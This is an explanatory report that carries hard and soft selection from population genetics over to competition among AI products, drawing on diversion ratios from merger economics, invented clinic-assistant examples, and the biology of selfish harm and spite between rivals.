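# Hard and soft selection among AI systems: when success depends on beating rivals for a fixed number of places

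## What hard and soft selection mean in population genetics

The geneticist Bruce Wallace introduced the terms hard selection and soft selection in 1968. They come from population genetics, which studies how inherited variants become more or less common over generations. Under hard selection, an individual's survival or reproduction depends on its own quality, regardless of how good the others are. Under soft selection, a fixed number of places goes to the best of those present, so an individual that succeeds among weak competitors may fail among strong ones. The terms are relevant to AI because developers retire some models and build successors from others, and customers keep some products and drop the rest. Some of these systems only have to be good enough to be kept, while others have to displace a rival.

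*All types of selection can exist in two basic forms*, a chapter of Frozen Evolution, illustrates the difference with two ways of culling animals. Removing every animal under 30 kilograms is hard selection, while removing the smallest quarter of the population is soft selection. A 35-kilogram animal always survives the first cull, but it survives the second only if enough of the other animals are smaller.

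### Absolute and relative fitness

Natural selection happens when heritable differences between individuals affect how many offspring they leave. Agrawal (2010), in *Ecological Determinants of Mutation Load and Inbreeding Depression in Subdivided Populations*, defines fitness as the number of offspring an individual contributes to the next generation.

Absolute fitness is that number or, for a single stage of life, the chance of getting through it. Relative fitness is absolute fitness divided by that of another type or by the population's average. A type that leaves 1.2 offspring where its rival leaves 0.8 has a relative fitness of 1.5, and so does a type that leaves 0.6 where its rival leaves 0.4, in a population that is dying out.

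Geneticists mostly work with the relative figure because it is enough to predict how the shares of two types change, though it doesn't show how many individuals there are. In *The struggle for existence* (2012), Mallet complains that the founders of population genetics wrote their models almost entirely in terms of shares, and that textbooks have since treated selection and population size as separate subjects. Wallace's distinction between hard and soft selection concerns how the two are connected.

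### The deaths that selection seemed to require

The distinction arose from the problem of counting the losses that natural selection requires. In 1957 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many it takes to replace an old variant of a gene with a better one. Carriers of the old variant must die more often, or breed less, until none are left, and Haldane called these extra losses selective deaths. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) retraces the calculation. If a share p of a population of constant size N already has the better variant, and 1 − s carriers of the old variant survive for every carrier of the new one, there are s(1 − p)N selective deaths in each generation. The total over the whole replacement hardly depends on s, because a small advantage causes few deaths per generation but needs many more generations.

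Haldane estimated the total at 20 to 30 times N. From the limited data of the time, he also supposed that selective deaths could remove about a tenth of a population per generation. At 30N deaths per replacement and 0.1N per generation, a species could manage one replacement every 300 generations. Later comparisons of proteins between species seemed to show a much faster rate. The geneticist Motoo Kimura concluded that most of the changes made no difference to fitness and so required no selective deaths, an idea that became the neutral theory of molecular evolution.

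Harmful mutations raise the same difficulty, and biologists call the resulting loss of fitness the genetic load. One estimate is that each human acquires 2.2 new harmful mutations. *Accounting for the genetic load in assisted reproductive technology* uses that figure to calculate that average fitness is about 11 per cent of a mutation-free person's. If selection were entirely hard, only about one zygote in nine would live to adulthood, and a couple would need about eighteen conceptions to raise two adults.

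Wallace's 1968 chapter, "Polymorphism, Population Size, and Genetic Load", offered a solution by dropping the assumption, made in both calculations, that selective deaths add to all other deaths. Most species produce far more young than their surroundings can support, so crowding will kill the surplus whatever genes the young carry. If the worse types make up more than their share of that surplus, selection proceeds without raising the total number of deaths.

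The names come from currency trading, as *Implications of Habitat Choice for Protected Polymorphisms* (Ravigné, Olivieri and Dieckmann, 2004) explains. A soft currency buys anything at home and almost nothing abroad, so its value depends on where its holder is. Wallace, who returned to the subject in "Hard and Soft Selection Revisited" (1975), defined soft selection as dependent on both density and frequency and hard selection as dependent on neither. Selection is density-dependent when a type's fitness changes with the number of individuals present, and frequency-dependent when fitness changes with each type's share of the population. A field experiment on bank voles, reported in *Frequency and Density-Dependent Selection on Life-History Strategies* (Mappes, Koivula and colleagues, 2008), found both kinds of dependence at once. Females that put great effort into reproduction did best where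 voles were numerous but females like themselves were rare.

### Two hundred juveniles and a hundred places

Suppose a population produces 200 juveniles, half of type A and half of type B. An A juvenile survives to adulthood with probability 0.9 and a B juvenile with probability 0.6. If nothing else limits numbers, 90 A and 60 B grow up, for a total of 150 adults. Under this kind of selection, called hard selection, the population has 30 fewer adults than the 180 it would have had if all the juveniles had been A.

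If the habitat can hold only 100 adults, the same 150 juveniles survive the hazards and compete for 100 places, each with a two-in-three chance of getting one. The result is 60 A and 40 B. If all the juveniles had been A, 180 would have competed and 100 would still have got places. This is soft selection, and the B members do not reduce the number of adults. Bell, Kovach and colleagues (2021) write in *The ecological causes and consequences of hard and soft selection* that soft selection mostly affects "which, but not how many, individuals survive and reproduce", whereas under hard selection a population badly matched to its environment can shrink substantially.

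A's share of the adults is 60 per cent in both cases, so the share alone can't be used to tell the two kinds of selection apart. They differ in the total number of adults and in how an A juvenile's chance of reaching adulthood changes as A spreads. If p is the share of juveniles that are A, then 200 × (0.6 + 0.3p) juveniles survive the hazards and compete for 100 places. An A juvenile's overall chance is therefore 0.9 × 100 / [200 × (0.6 + 0.3p)], or 0.45 / (0.6 + 0.3p).

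| Share of A among juveniles | Adults, hard | A's chance, hard | Adults, soft | A's chance, soft | B's chance, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 120 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Half | 150 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Almost all | 180 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Under soft selection, an A juvenile's chance falls from 0.75 to 0.5 because its competitors have improved, even though its own ability to survive hasn't changed. The ratio between the two types stays at 1.5 in every row. This agrees with the model in *Noncovarying storage effect* (Kim and Schneider, 2025), where a type's absolute fitness under soft selection depends on frequency while its relative fitness stays constant, and under hard selection the population size changes instead. The table also shows why each B that dies young improves the odds for the rest under soft selection, and why its death makes no difference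 when juveniles don't compete for places.

In the same example, Haldane's selective deaths replace deaths from crowding and don't add to the total. The hazards kill 50 juveniles in the mixed population. Of these, 20 would have died even if all the juveniles had been A, and the other 30 are selective deaths. Crowding then kills 50 more, for a total of 100. In an all-A population, the hazards would have killed 20 and crowding 80, which is also 100.

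Selection still has limits. A second Frozen Evolution chapter, *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection*, acknowledges that selection can favour only a limited number of traits at one time, so its title is too strong. Selection cannot remove more surplus young than the population produces. Matheson and colleagues give the limit for a simple life cycle. If each adult leaves k juveniles on which selection can act, and a better variant starts at a share p₀, replacements must be at least −ln(p₀)/ln(k) generations apart. If p₀ is one in ten thousand, the minimum is 97 generations when k is 1.1, which corresponds to Haldane's tenth, and about 13 when k is 2. In a population held at a constant size by crowding, the limit slows adaptation but does not threaten survival.

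Haldane's figure of one tenth for the share of deaths that are selective may have been far too low. Matheson and colleagues used records of 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, grown in eight combinations of place, water and crowding. They found that the selective share of deaths ranged from 8.5 to 95 per cent. The plants grew in experimental plots over one season, so the results show that a high share is possible but not how common it is in nature.

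In the juvenile example, a lottery among the survivors decided who got the places, and A did better only because more of its juveniles survived to enter it. Strict ranking would be harsher on B. If A always beat B and the hazards played no part, 100 A juveniles would take all 100 places and B would vanish in a generation.

Whether selection is hard or soft also depends on the order of events. If crowding comes first, it cuts the 200 juveniles at random to 50 A and 50 B, and the hazards then leave 45 A and 30 B adults. An all-A population would have left 90 adults, and an A juvenile's chance of surviving is 0.45 whatever the mix of types. Selection is now hard, despite the limit of 100. A cap on numbers produces soft selection only when the places are filled after differences in quality have begun to have an effect, a point that Ravigné and colleagues trace to work by Timothy Prout in 1980.

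### Two uses of the same words

Biologists also use the terms in another sense, for the many species that live in patches. Selection is soft if each patch sends a fixed number of offspring into the next generation, and hard if that number depends on how well the patch's members did. This usage grew out of two older models that Wallace had not been writing about.

In Howard Levene's 1953 model, young individuals spread from a common pool into different habitats, selection acts within each habitat, crowding reduces each habitat's population to a constant number, and the survivors pool and breed. Everett Dempster replied in 1955 with a model in which the survivors pool before crowding reduces their numbers, so a habitat full of well-adapted individuals contributes more. Karlin (1976) credited the distinction between hard and soft selection to Wallace and also cited Dempster. Freddy Christiansen's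 1975 paper is also commonly cited for applying the terms to groups. For example, *Group selection and the shifting balance* cites it when calling selection hard because the size of a local group depends on its average fitness.

Levene was interested in how different types can coexist, and whether they do can depend strongly on whether selection is hard or soft. The CSHL Press textbook note *Balancing Selection in a Heterogeneous Environment* gives the example of an insect that lays half its eggs on each of two host plants. Type *a* survives twice as well as type *b* on one plant and a third as well on the other. Under soft selection, where each plant yields a fixed number of adults, a rare *a* multiplies by the average of 2 and 1/3, about 1.17, and a rare *b* by the average of 1/2 and 3, which is 1.75. Each type recovers whenever it becomes scarce, so both persist. Under hard selection,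 where each plant yields as many adults as survive on it, the type with the better average survival replaces the other.

The two usages can give the same case opposite labels. Suppose the 100 A juveniles are in one pond and the 100 B juveniles are in another. If each pond must send out 50 adults, A gains nothing from being better, because A competes only with A. If the ponds instead send out all their survivors, 90 A and 60 B, and a food shortage then cuts the combined population to 100, 60 A and 40 B remain. Under the group usage, this second case is hard selection because the ponds' outputs vary. Under the usage based on competition between individuals, it is soft selection because an A juvenile's chance of surviving would drop from 0.6 to 0.5 if the other pond also held A.

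Competition between individuals is the useful starting point for AI systems, because a contract or a customer goes to one particular system and there is no common breeding pool afterwards. The group models also include the scale of competition, which the other usage leaves out. Individuals may compete for places with a few neighbours or with the whole population. This matters because an able competitor gains little from its ability if its only rivals are equally able.

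### Between the two poles

Few biologists now expect selection to be purely hard or purely soft. Reed, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Competitive interactions affect introgression and population viability amidst maladaptive hybridization*, use David Reznick's 2016 image of an environment with a limited number of "ecological vacancies" to explain how a single trait can be under both. A large body may help an animal keep warm, which depends on the climate and not on its neighbours. It may also help the animal win a territory, which depends on being larger than its rivals when there are more contenders than vacancies. Start (2020), in *Ecological rigidity and the hardness of selection in the wild*, also treats hard and soft selection as able to act at the same time.

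Agrawal makes the related point that softness belongs to a trait and not to a whole population. Toad tadpoles in a pond with little food compete for it, so a mutation that slows feeding does less harm where many others feed slowly too. A mutation that deforms the legs is just as bad in any pond. For the range between the poles Agrawal takes up a formula of Michael Whitlock's, which uses the group sense of the terms:

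fitness = (1 − b) × (q / local average) + b × (q / overall average)

Here q is an individual's genetic quality, and b runs from 0, where only the comparison with neighbours counts, to 1, where only the comparison with the whole population does. In Agrawal's own model, competition from another species makes selection harder. A pond of good feeders takes food from the other species and sends out more young, so feeding well is an advantage even when all of an individual's neighbours of its own species feed equally well. The hardness of selection on feeding ability is 0 without a competing species and 0.5 when an equally capable one makes up half the animals feeding in the pond.

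When soft and hard selection act in turn, they can favour different types. Reed and colleagues simulated a salmon-like fish that first competes for 500 spawning slots, which go strictly by rank on a competitive trait. If 600 fish arrive, the lowest-ranked 100 don't spawn. This is soft selection. The offspring then undergo hard selection, surviving or dying according to how well a second trait fits the environment, whatever the other fish are like. The researchers added outsiders, such as farm escapes, that fitted the environment badly. When the outsiders were weak competitors, they won few slots and the population kept its numbers. When they were strong competitors, they took slots from locals and their genes spread, so the population became less fit for its environment and declined. Real farmed salmon seem to spawn less successfully than wild ones, so not every escape will have this effect.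 But the simulation shows that success in competing for limited places can spread a type that leaves the whole population worse off in absolute terms.

### Places among AI systems

For an AI system, a place is whatever it must hold to keep being used or copied. A leaderboard has one top rank, and a system can lose it without getting any worse. A contract that goes to a single vendor shuts out the other bidders for as long as it runs. Compute, the processor time used to train and run models, is fixed in the short term, so hours given to one system are not available to another. But when demand grows, a system can gain a new customer without taking one from a rival. Hardly anyone has applied Wallace's terms to these cases, so whether selection is hard or soft in each has to be judged from how places open up and the rule by which systems get them.

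## How to tell whether AI systems are competing for a fixed number of places

The most useful evidence of whether AI systems face hard or soft selection is what happens to a system's places when it fails. Selection is soft if rivals take over the places and hard if the places vanish or stay empty. Nobody can measure this without first defining the places and checking that selection is happening.

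In an invented region with 1,000 medical clinics, 600 pay a monthly subscription for an AI assistant that turns recorded consultations into medical notes. Two hundred of them use an assistant called Ash, 250 use Birch and 150 use Cedar. The other 400 write their notes by hand.

### What spreads, and into which places

Selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal copying, and all three must apply to the same thing. With AI systems, that thing could be a model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training), a prompt, a whole firm, or the design of an agent (a model plus the tools and instructions it needs to carry out tasks). If Ash, Birch and Cedar all run on the same model, the contest between them can't change which weights spread, because the weights don't vary. The assistants do differ in their prompts and in the code that checks drug names. Each vendor builds its next version from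 the last, so prompts and code pass down a lineage, a line of systems in which later ones inherit from earlier ones. Copying is also unequal, since over the past year Birch grew from 150 clinics to 250 while Cedar fell from 200 to 150.

That still isn't enough if Birch grew for some other reason, such as having more salespeople. In that case, selection is acting on firms, and Birch's prompts are used more only because Birch grew. A vendor that writes new prompts from scratch every year still competes for clinics, but the success of the old prompts has no effect on the new ones.

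The place here is one clinic's subscription, and the clinic's manager chooses which system gets it each month. Real cases are often messier because customers use several systems at once, which economists call multi-homing. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to any of hundreds of models. Two popular coding apps and two popular chat apps each used a mix of models. A new model can enter such an app without pushing another out, so the place that only one model can hold is a single request rather than a customer.

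The exact rule for filling places also matters, and it can be hard to determine even in a laboratory. Abbara, Pagani and colleagues (2024), in *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs*, modelled an earlier experiment in which bacteria grew in separate cultures and the experimenters regularly moved diluted samples to fresh medium. If every culture passes on the same number of cells however well it grew, selection is soft in the group sense. But the experimenters had diluted every culture by the same factor, so a denser culture would pass on more cells. Mutant and ordinary cultures differed in density after growth, which suggested hard selection. Without full growth curves, Abbara and colleagues couldn't tell which kind of selection had occurred, so they ran their model with each, and their main conclusions held in both cases. Similarly, selection is soft if a company keeps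 ten agents from each of its teams, and hard if it keeps a tenth of the agents each team has built.

### What rivals gain when a system fails

Economists who assess mergers already have a measure of what happens to a loser's customers. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, define the diversion ratio between two products as the share of customers leaving one product, after a price rise, who switch to the other. Regulators care about it because a merged firm can raise the price of one product more safely if many of the customers who leave will buy its other one. Adding up the ratios for all rivals gives the total, δ:

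δ = places gained by all rivals ÷ places lost by the system that failed

The rest of the customers go to what economists call the outside option, which usually means buying nothing. If rivals gain everything the loser loses, δ is 1, and if they gain nothing, it is 0. This report uses δ as an index of how soft selection is, from 0 for fully hard to 1 for fully soft, though economists and population geneticists do not use it this way. δ could be 1 without any selection if clinic managers chose a replacement by drawing lots, because the better assistants would have no advantage.

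Suppose a licensing dispute takes Ash off the market for a month, and Birch and Cedar together grow from 400 clinics to 560. They had already been adding 20 clinics a month between them, so only 140 of the 160 new subscriptions are due to Ash's absence, 90 for Birch and 50 for Cedar. The other 60 of Ash's 200 clinics go back to writing notes by hand. δ is therefore 140/200, or 0.7. Ignoring the background growth would give 0.8.

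Correcting for what would have happened anyway is the hard part in practice. In *An Experimental Approach to Merger Evaluation*, Conlon and Mortimer (2016) removed four best-selling snacks, one at a time, from 66 vending machines in Chicago-area office buildings, for two and a half to three weeks each. Total sales could change by more than 20 per cent from one week to the next, far more than any one snack contributed. Compared with all the ordinary weeks, total sales seemed to rise when Snickers was removed, and the other snacks seemed to gain about twice what Snickers had lost. A δ of 2 makes no sense if the snacks are substitutes, so the researchers kept only comparison weeks in which total sales were higher than in the weeks without Snickers, but by no more than the expected sales of Snickers.

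With that filter, customers bought nothing instead in 47 to 50 per cent of the lost sales for each of the four snacks, which puts δ at just over 0.5. This agreement is a little suspicious, because a filter that admits any drop between zero and the full loss will tend to give an answer near half, whatever the customers did. When Conlon and Mortimer also required the shares for every snack and for no purchase to add up to one, δ came out at 0.77 for Snickers and 0.64 for Peanut M&M's. They advise some caution about this requirement because it influences the estimates so much. The requirement also treats the snacks as if every machine had stocked all of them. The experiment is therefore more useful for showing how to measure diversion than for estimating how large δ usually is.

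The study also shows how badly small samples can mislead. In the raw figures, 89.5 per cent of lost Snickers sales went to Nestlé's non-chocolate sweets, but that figure came from three machines' worth of weekly sales. The final estimate was 0.7 per cent. The researchers had no normally stocked machines in the same building for comparison, because they feared that customers would go to other floors to find the missing snack. An online platform can make this comparison by hiding a product from some customers while others still see it.

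Even without deliberately removing a product, researchers can learn where its customers would go. Conlon, Mortimer and Sarkis (2022), in *2022 Federal Trade Commission Microeconomics Conference*, mention ranked choices, customer surveys and tests that show different search results to different people. *Product removal* describes how to use ordinary store sales to estimate diversion after a product has been permanently withdrawn. AI has close equivalents. Services break down, developers retire old models, and companies occasionally withdraw current ones, as Anthropic did with two models for a few weeks in 2026. OpenRouter also lets developers name a fallback model, which in effect records their second choice.

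These methods won't all give the same answer, because which customers leave depends on what drove them away. In one set of car data in Conlon and Mortimer (2021), second-choice figures, which imitate the removal of a car, showed around 30 per cent less switching to the outside option than a small price rise did. An estimate of δ from a complete outage may therefore be too high for a rival that only gets slightly worse or more expensive. An estimate of how much rivals gain from a particular kind of failure should come from failures of that kind.

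Fradkin provides some of the earliest evidence on diversion among language models, based on new releases instead of removals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clearly fell, while usage of DeepSeek's, OpenAI's and Meta's models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users quickly without a visible drop in usage of any of the models chosen for comparison. Fradkin takes this as a sign that some releases expand the market.

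That is plausible, but it doesn't show that δ was near 0. Daily usage on OpenRouter grew from around 50 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to over 250 billion between January and April 2025. When a market grows that fast, a model can lose many requests to a newcomer while its total usage stays flat. The data also leave out people who use ChatGPT through its own app, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was free at first, but with a limit on each developer's use.

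### Changing the competitors and the crowding

Biologists run a parallel test by changing how many competitors an individual faces and how good they are. Walker and Spigler (2024), in *Experimental evidence of inbreeding depression for competitive ability and its population-level consequences*, did this with a wild flower, *Sabatia angularis*. They sowed pots with inbred seed, with outcrossed seed (from unrelated parents), which produces more vigorous plants, or with an even mixture, at densities from 10 to 640 seeds per pot. After about 90 days, plants in the outcrossed pots were much larger on average than those in the other pots, but only when a pot held fewer than ten young plants. In more crowded pots, average size was about the same whatever the seed.

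So the better plants raised the average when there was room to grow, but under crowding they gained at their neighbours' expense. The researchers interpret this as a gradient from hard to soft selection. Sizes were also more unequal in the mixed pots, as expected if strong plants hold weak ones back, though mixing large and small plants would produce some of that inequality anyway. The researchers measured leaf area in young plants, not number of offspring, so their conclusion about selection relies on earlier work linking the two in this species.

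The ratio between two types can stay constant under soft selection, as it did for the juveniles, so anyone borrowing the method has to look at how many places each type gets as well as which does better. In *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance*, the informative measure is the difference between two cell types' fitness, which changes with the mix only when the cells share a fixed supply of nutrients.

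An online marketplace could run a version of this test on the clinics without taking anything off the market. Suppose it randomly divides 300 clinics that have no assistant into three groups of 100. The first group sees only Cedar, and 40 clinics subscribe to it. Cedar gets 34 clinics in the second group, which also sees a weak rival, and 16 in the third, which also sees a strong one. Cedar is the same product each time, so under hard selection it would have got about 40 in every group. Showing the clinics five rivals instead of one would test the effect of crowding.

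### When the ability to win contests matters most

Crowding can change what selection favours even if the systems themselves stay the same. Masel (2014), in *Eco-evolutionary "fitness" in 3 dimensions*, built this into a single equation for population growth. Each type has an ability c to win contests for territory or mates, separate from how fast it breeds. The growth of type i is:

bᵢNᵢ × (1 − D + (cᵢ/mean c)D) × (1 − D) − μᵢNᵢ

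Nᵢ is the number of individuals of type i, bᵢ is their birth rate and μᵢ is their death rate from causes other than crowding. D, the measure of crowding, is the share of the territory that the present population needs. In an almost empty habitat, D is close to 0, the first bracket is close to 1 for every type, and c hardly matters. In a crowded habitat, the bracket is close to cᵢ divided by the average c. If the types breed equally fast, c has no effect on the growth of the whole population, because the other types lose whatever one type gains by winning contests.

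If a rare type is 20 per cent better than average at winning contests, the first bracket is 1 + 0.2D. The second bracket, 1 − D, is the room still available, which shrinks as crowding rises.

| Crowding, D | Contest factor (first bracket) | Room left, 1 − D | Extra growth due to the advantage, as a share of the birth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
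| 0.9 | 1.18 | 0.1 | 0.018 |

The contest factor keeps rising as the habitat fills, from 1.02 to 1.18, but the extra growth is greatest at medium crowding. There are few contests when the habitat is nearly empty, and winning them adds little growth when it is nearly full because few places are open.

Bertram and Masel (2017), in *Density-dependent selection and the limits of relative fitness*, found the same hump in a different model, in which offspring land at random on vacant territories. An offspring that lands alone takes the territory, and where several land together, c affects which one gets it. Adults never lose a territory to a newcomer, much as a vendor with a signed contract keeps its customer until the contract runs out.

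Among the clinics, 600 of 1,000 possible places are taken, so D is 0.6. A new assistant with a 20 per cent advantage in contests would have a contest factor of 1.12. But if 340 of the clinics that write notes by hand would never buy an assistant, there are only 660 possible places, D is 0.91 and the factor is 1.18. D can't be used in place of δ, because a market can be nearly full and still have customers who would go without if their supplier failed.

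Masel also explains how to measure the separate abilities. Growth at low density shows how fast a type breeds, while contests between pairs of types at high density reflect both breeding speed and c. For AI products, the nearest equivalents are how fast a product spreads among customers who don't have one yet, and how often it replaces a rival that a customer already has. A product that does well at one may not do well at the other. Studies that Masel cites found that strong competitors in the single-celled *Paramecium* and in fruit flies tended to grow more slowly when uncrowded.

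### Where the test goes wrong

The δ of 0.7 for the clinics depends on who counts as a rival. If 40 of the 60 clinics that seemed to go back to handwriting were in fact pasting their recordings into a general-purpose chatbot, and the chatbot counts as a rival, δ is 180/200, or 0.9. If instead one company owns both Ash and Birch, and selection acts on the company, then it lost 110 clinics overall, of which Cedar gained 50, so δ is 0.45.

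Merger cases depend on the same choice. When the grocery chain Whole Foods wanted to buy Wild Oats in 2007, the US Federal Trade Commission argued that the market consisted of premium natural and organic supermarkets. Whole Foods argued that it included ordinary grocery stores. As Conlon and Mortimer recount in the vending-machine paper, the merger first went ahead under the wider definition and was later undone under the narrower one. Their own experiment has the same feature as the Ash and Birch example. The two products that gained most when Snickers was removed were Peanut M&M's and Twix, and Mars makes all three. Much of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained from Claude 3.5 Sonnet likewise stayed with Anthropic.

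The value of δ also depends on the period over which it is measured. Suppose a health authority pays for exactly 600 subscriptions this year, 200 of them for Ash. If Ash closes down, all 200 of its clinics go to Birch and Cedar, and δ is 1. But the authority expands the scheme when it likes the results. In three years it would pay for 900 subscriptions with Ash in the market, 300 of them for Ash, but only 750 without Ash. The rivals would then have 750 clinics instead of 600, a gain of 150 against Ash's loss of 300, so δ is 0.5. Over a very short period, δ can be misleadingly low. If Ash breaks down for an afternoon, most clinics will wait, and δ will be close to 0 even if a permanent closure would send every one of them to a rival.

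Market shares are a poor substitute for this comparison, especially when a market is growing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes what happened after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose weights anyone can download. Open models gained considerable market share on OpenRouter, but weekly usage of the leading US laboratories' closed models rose from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, so the closed models gained places even as their share fell. They might have gained even more without R1, which is why the comparison has to be with what would have happened otherwise. Bertram and Masel similarly think relative fitness is least reliable when a population is far from a stable size, as with wild fruit flies, which go through seasonal booms and busts.

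A contest may also be more local than it looks. Walker and Spigler point out that *Sabatia* plants in the wild crowd each other over a few centimetres, so the average density of a whole meadow is a poor guide to the crowding around any one plant. In the region, Birch and Cedar picked up 90 and 50 of Ash's clinics. Their market shares would predict 87.5 and 52.5, a method of prediction common in merger cases, and the close match suggests one contest across the whole region. But if Ash and Birch only handled children's medicine and Cedar only handled dentistry, Birch would gain all 140 clinics and Cedar none. The total δ would still be 0.7, although Cedar wouldn't be competing with Ash at all. Only the separate ratio for each rival shows how local the contest is.

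Selection can also be soft at one stage and hard at the next. A buyer may first apply a threshold rule, which keeps every candidate above a fixed standard, and then a rank rule, which keeps a fixed number of the best. Suppose eight assistants apply for three places on an approved list, and the authority first rejects any that makes errors in more than 2 per cent of its notes. Whether an assistant passes this test does not depend on the others. If five pass and one of the top three later drops out, the fourth moves up and δ is 1. If only three pass and one drops out, no other assistant can take its place and δ is 0. The rules are the same in both cases, so δ depends on how many assistants pass the threshold.

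According to Start, we largely don't know how much hard and soft selection occurs in nature. For AI systems, the practical approach is to measure each stage separately. For example, if only six out of ten tenders have more qualified bidders than places, the average δ is 0.6, although no single tender has that value.

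## When harming a rival pays

A competitor can win places by getting better or by making a rival worse. Harming a rival is useless under hard selection, but under soft selection it can win the attacker more places even if the attack also weakens the attacker. The damage needed for a net gain depends mostly on how many competitors share the freed places.

### Two, four or twenty competitors

Suppose 400 clinics in another invented region always have one AI assistant each, and Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm have 100 clinics apiece. Ash's vendor changes its file format so that Birch can no longer read patients' older notes. The change annoys some of Ash's customers, and Ash loses 6 clinics while Birch loses 30. These 36 clinics choose again, and 9 go to each of the four assistants. Ash ends up with 103 clinics, Birch with 79, and Cedar and Elm with 109 each.

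In general, an actor in a population fixed at N pays c places to cost a rival h places. That frees c + h places, of which the actor gets back one Nth. Its net gain is (c + h)/N − c, which is positive when

h > (N − 1)c

With two competitors, the actor benefits if its rival loses even slightly more than it does. With four, the rival has to lose more than three times as much as the actor, and with twenty, more than nineteen times. Ash's vendor needed to make Birch lose more than 18 clinics, and Birch lost 30. If twenty assistants with 100 clinics each had shared the region, Birch would have had to lose more than 114 clinics, which is impossible because it would have had only 100.

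The inequality is a rearrangement of a result in Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*. They point to male fig wasps as a possible case of the effect of N. The males fight over the females inside a single fig, and they fight much more intensely when the fig contains fewer males.

Cedar and Elm gained more from the format change than Ash did. The clinics that left Birch could choose any assistant, and Ash's vendor could not keep them for itself. Patel and colleagues compare the reduced competition to a public good, an idea they credit to the economist Gordon Tullock. All the remaining competitors benefit, but only the attacker gives anything up, so each would rather someone else did the harm. This problem disappears when there are only two competitors, because there are no bystanders to benefit.

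The calculation assumes that the effects are small compared with what each competitor holds. Because c includes all of the attacker's losses, fines, a damaged reputation and retaliation all raise the threshold that h must exceed. But h is the total loss to all rivals, so a single act that hurts all of them can exceed even a high threshold. For example, if a change among twenty assistants means that Ash loses 6 clinics and each of its 19 rivals loses 7, the rivals lose 133 in total, which is more than the 114 required.

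The result also depends on the freed places being split evenly. If they instead go to competitors in proportion to their size, an actor with market share s gains when h > c(1 − s)/s. An assistant with half the market then needs only h > c, however many small rivals it has, while one with a twentieth needs h > 19c. Market leaders may therefore have more reason than newcomers to harm rivals.

### When some of the places disappear

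In the biologists' calculation, every lost place goes to someone, so the diversion ratio δ is 1. In the earlier example with the clinics it was only 0.7. An extension of the inequality, which does not come from the biological papers, allows for such lower values. If competitors refill only a share δ of the freed places, the actor gets back δ(c + h)/N, and it gains when

h > c(N/δ − 1)

For four competitors, the damage threshold is 3c when δ is 1, 7c when δ is 0.5 and 39c when δ is 0.1. When δ is 0, no amount of damage is enough for harming a rival to pay. The next table shows the attack on Birch again, with the same immediate losses of 6 and 30 clinics.

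| δ | Ash | Birch | Cedar and Elm, each | All four | Ash's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 79 | 109 | 400 | 25.8% |
| 0.5 | 98.5 | 74.5 | 104.5 | 382 | 25.8% |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 70.9 | 100.9 | 367.6 | 25.8% |

Ash's share of the market rises from 25 per cent to about 25.8 per cent in every row, but Ash ends up with more clinics than it started with only in the first. When the competitors start out equal, h > (N − 1)c is the condition for a gain in share, whatever δ is. The extended inequality is the condition for a gain in numbers. A vendor that pays its staff out of subscriptions would regret the format change in the second and third rows. If the health authority instead gave a contract to whichever vendor had increased its market share, the change would help Ash in all three.

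In the formula, the attacker and the victim compete for the freed places along with everyone else. If c and h are instead their final losses, after all the clinics have settled, the thresholds are a little lower. With four competitors, h must exceed 6c when δ is 0.5 and 30c when δ is 0.1. This second version is easier to use with real diversion figures because it doesn't require an even split. A rival that picks up a share d of what the victim loses gains when h > c/d. In the earlier example, Birch picked up 90 of Ash's 200 clinics and Cedar picked up 50. Birch would therefore gain from harming Ash if Ash lost more than about 2.2 times as much as Birch did, while Cedar would gain only if Ash lost more than 4 times as much as Cedar did.

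### Selfish harm or spite

Biologists have argued for decades about what to call this kind of harm. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton suggested that natural selection could favour spite, in which an animal harms itself to harm another. Hamilton had at first thought this impossible but changed his mind after discussions with George Price, according to *Spite* (Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2001).

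The argument uses Hamilton's rule, which originally explained why animals help their relatives. Selection favours a behaviour if rb > c, where c is the cost to the actor, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is positive if the recipient is more likely than a random member of the population to carry the actor's genes, and negative if it is less likely. Harm makes b negative, so rb can be positive only if r is also negative.

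In a small population, r is negative between any two unrelated individuals. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, gives a short derivation. An individual's average relatedness to the whole population, including itself, has to be zero. It makes up 1/N of the population and its relatedness to itself is 1, so

1/N + r(N − 1)/N = 0, which gives r = −1/(N − 1)

Putting this r and b = −h into Hamilton's rule gives h/(N − 1) > c, the same inequality as before. Relatedness is −1/3 among four competitors and about −0.05 among twenty. Hamilton concluded that such harm could evolve only in tiny populations, which tend to die out anyway, and called it the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree".

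Patel and colleagues accept the inequality but don't call the format change spite. Ash lost 6 clinics at first, then gained 9 once the freed clinics had chosen again, so it finished 3 ahead. Patel and colleagues call this selfish harm, meaning harm that raises the actor's own success once reduced competition is counted, and keep the word spite for harm that leaves the actor worse off even then. The format change looks like spite if only the 6 clinics are counted as Ash's loss and the later gain is counted as a benefit from harming a negative relation.

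To keep the two apart, they put the actor, the victims and the bystanders in separate groups and measure relatedness to the victims against relatedness to the bystanders:

r = (Q₁ − Q₂)/(1 − Q₂)

Q₁ is the chance that the actor shares a gene with a victim, and Q₂ is the chance that it shares one with a bystander. If the actor picks its victims at random, the two chances are equal and r is 0, so random harm can spread only if the actor itself gains. Spite requires Q₁ to be lower than Q₂, so the actor has to harm individuals that are less related to it than bystanders are.

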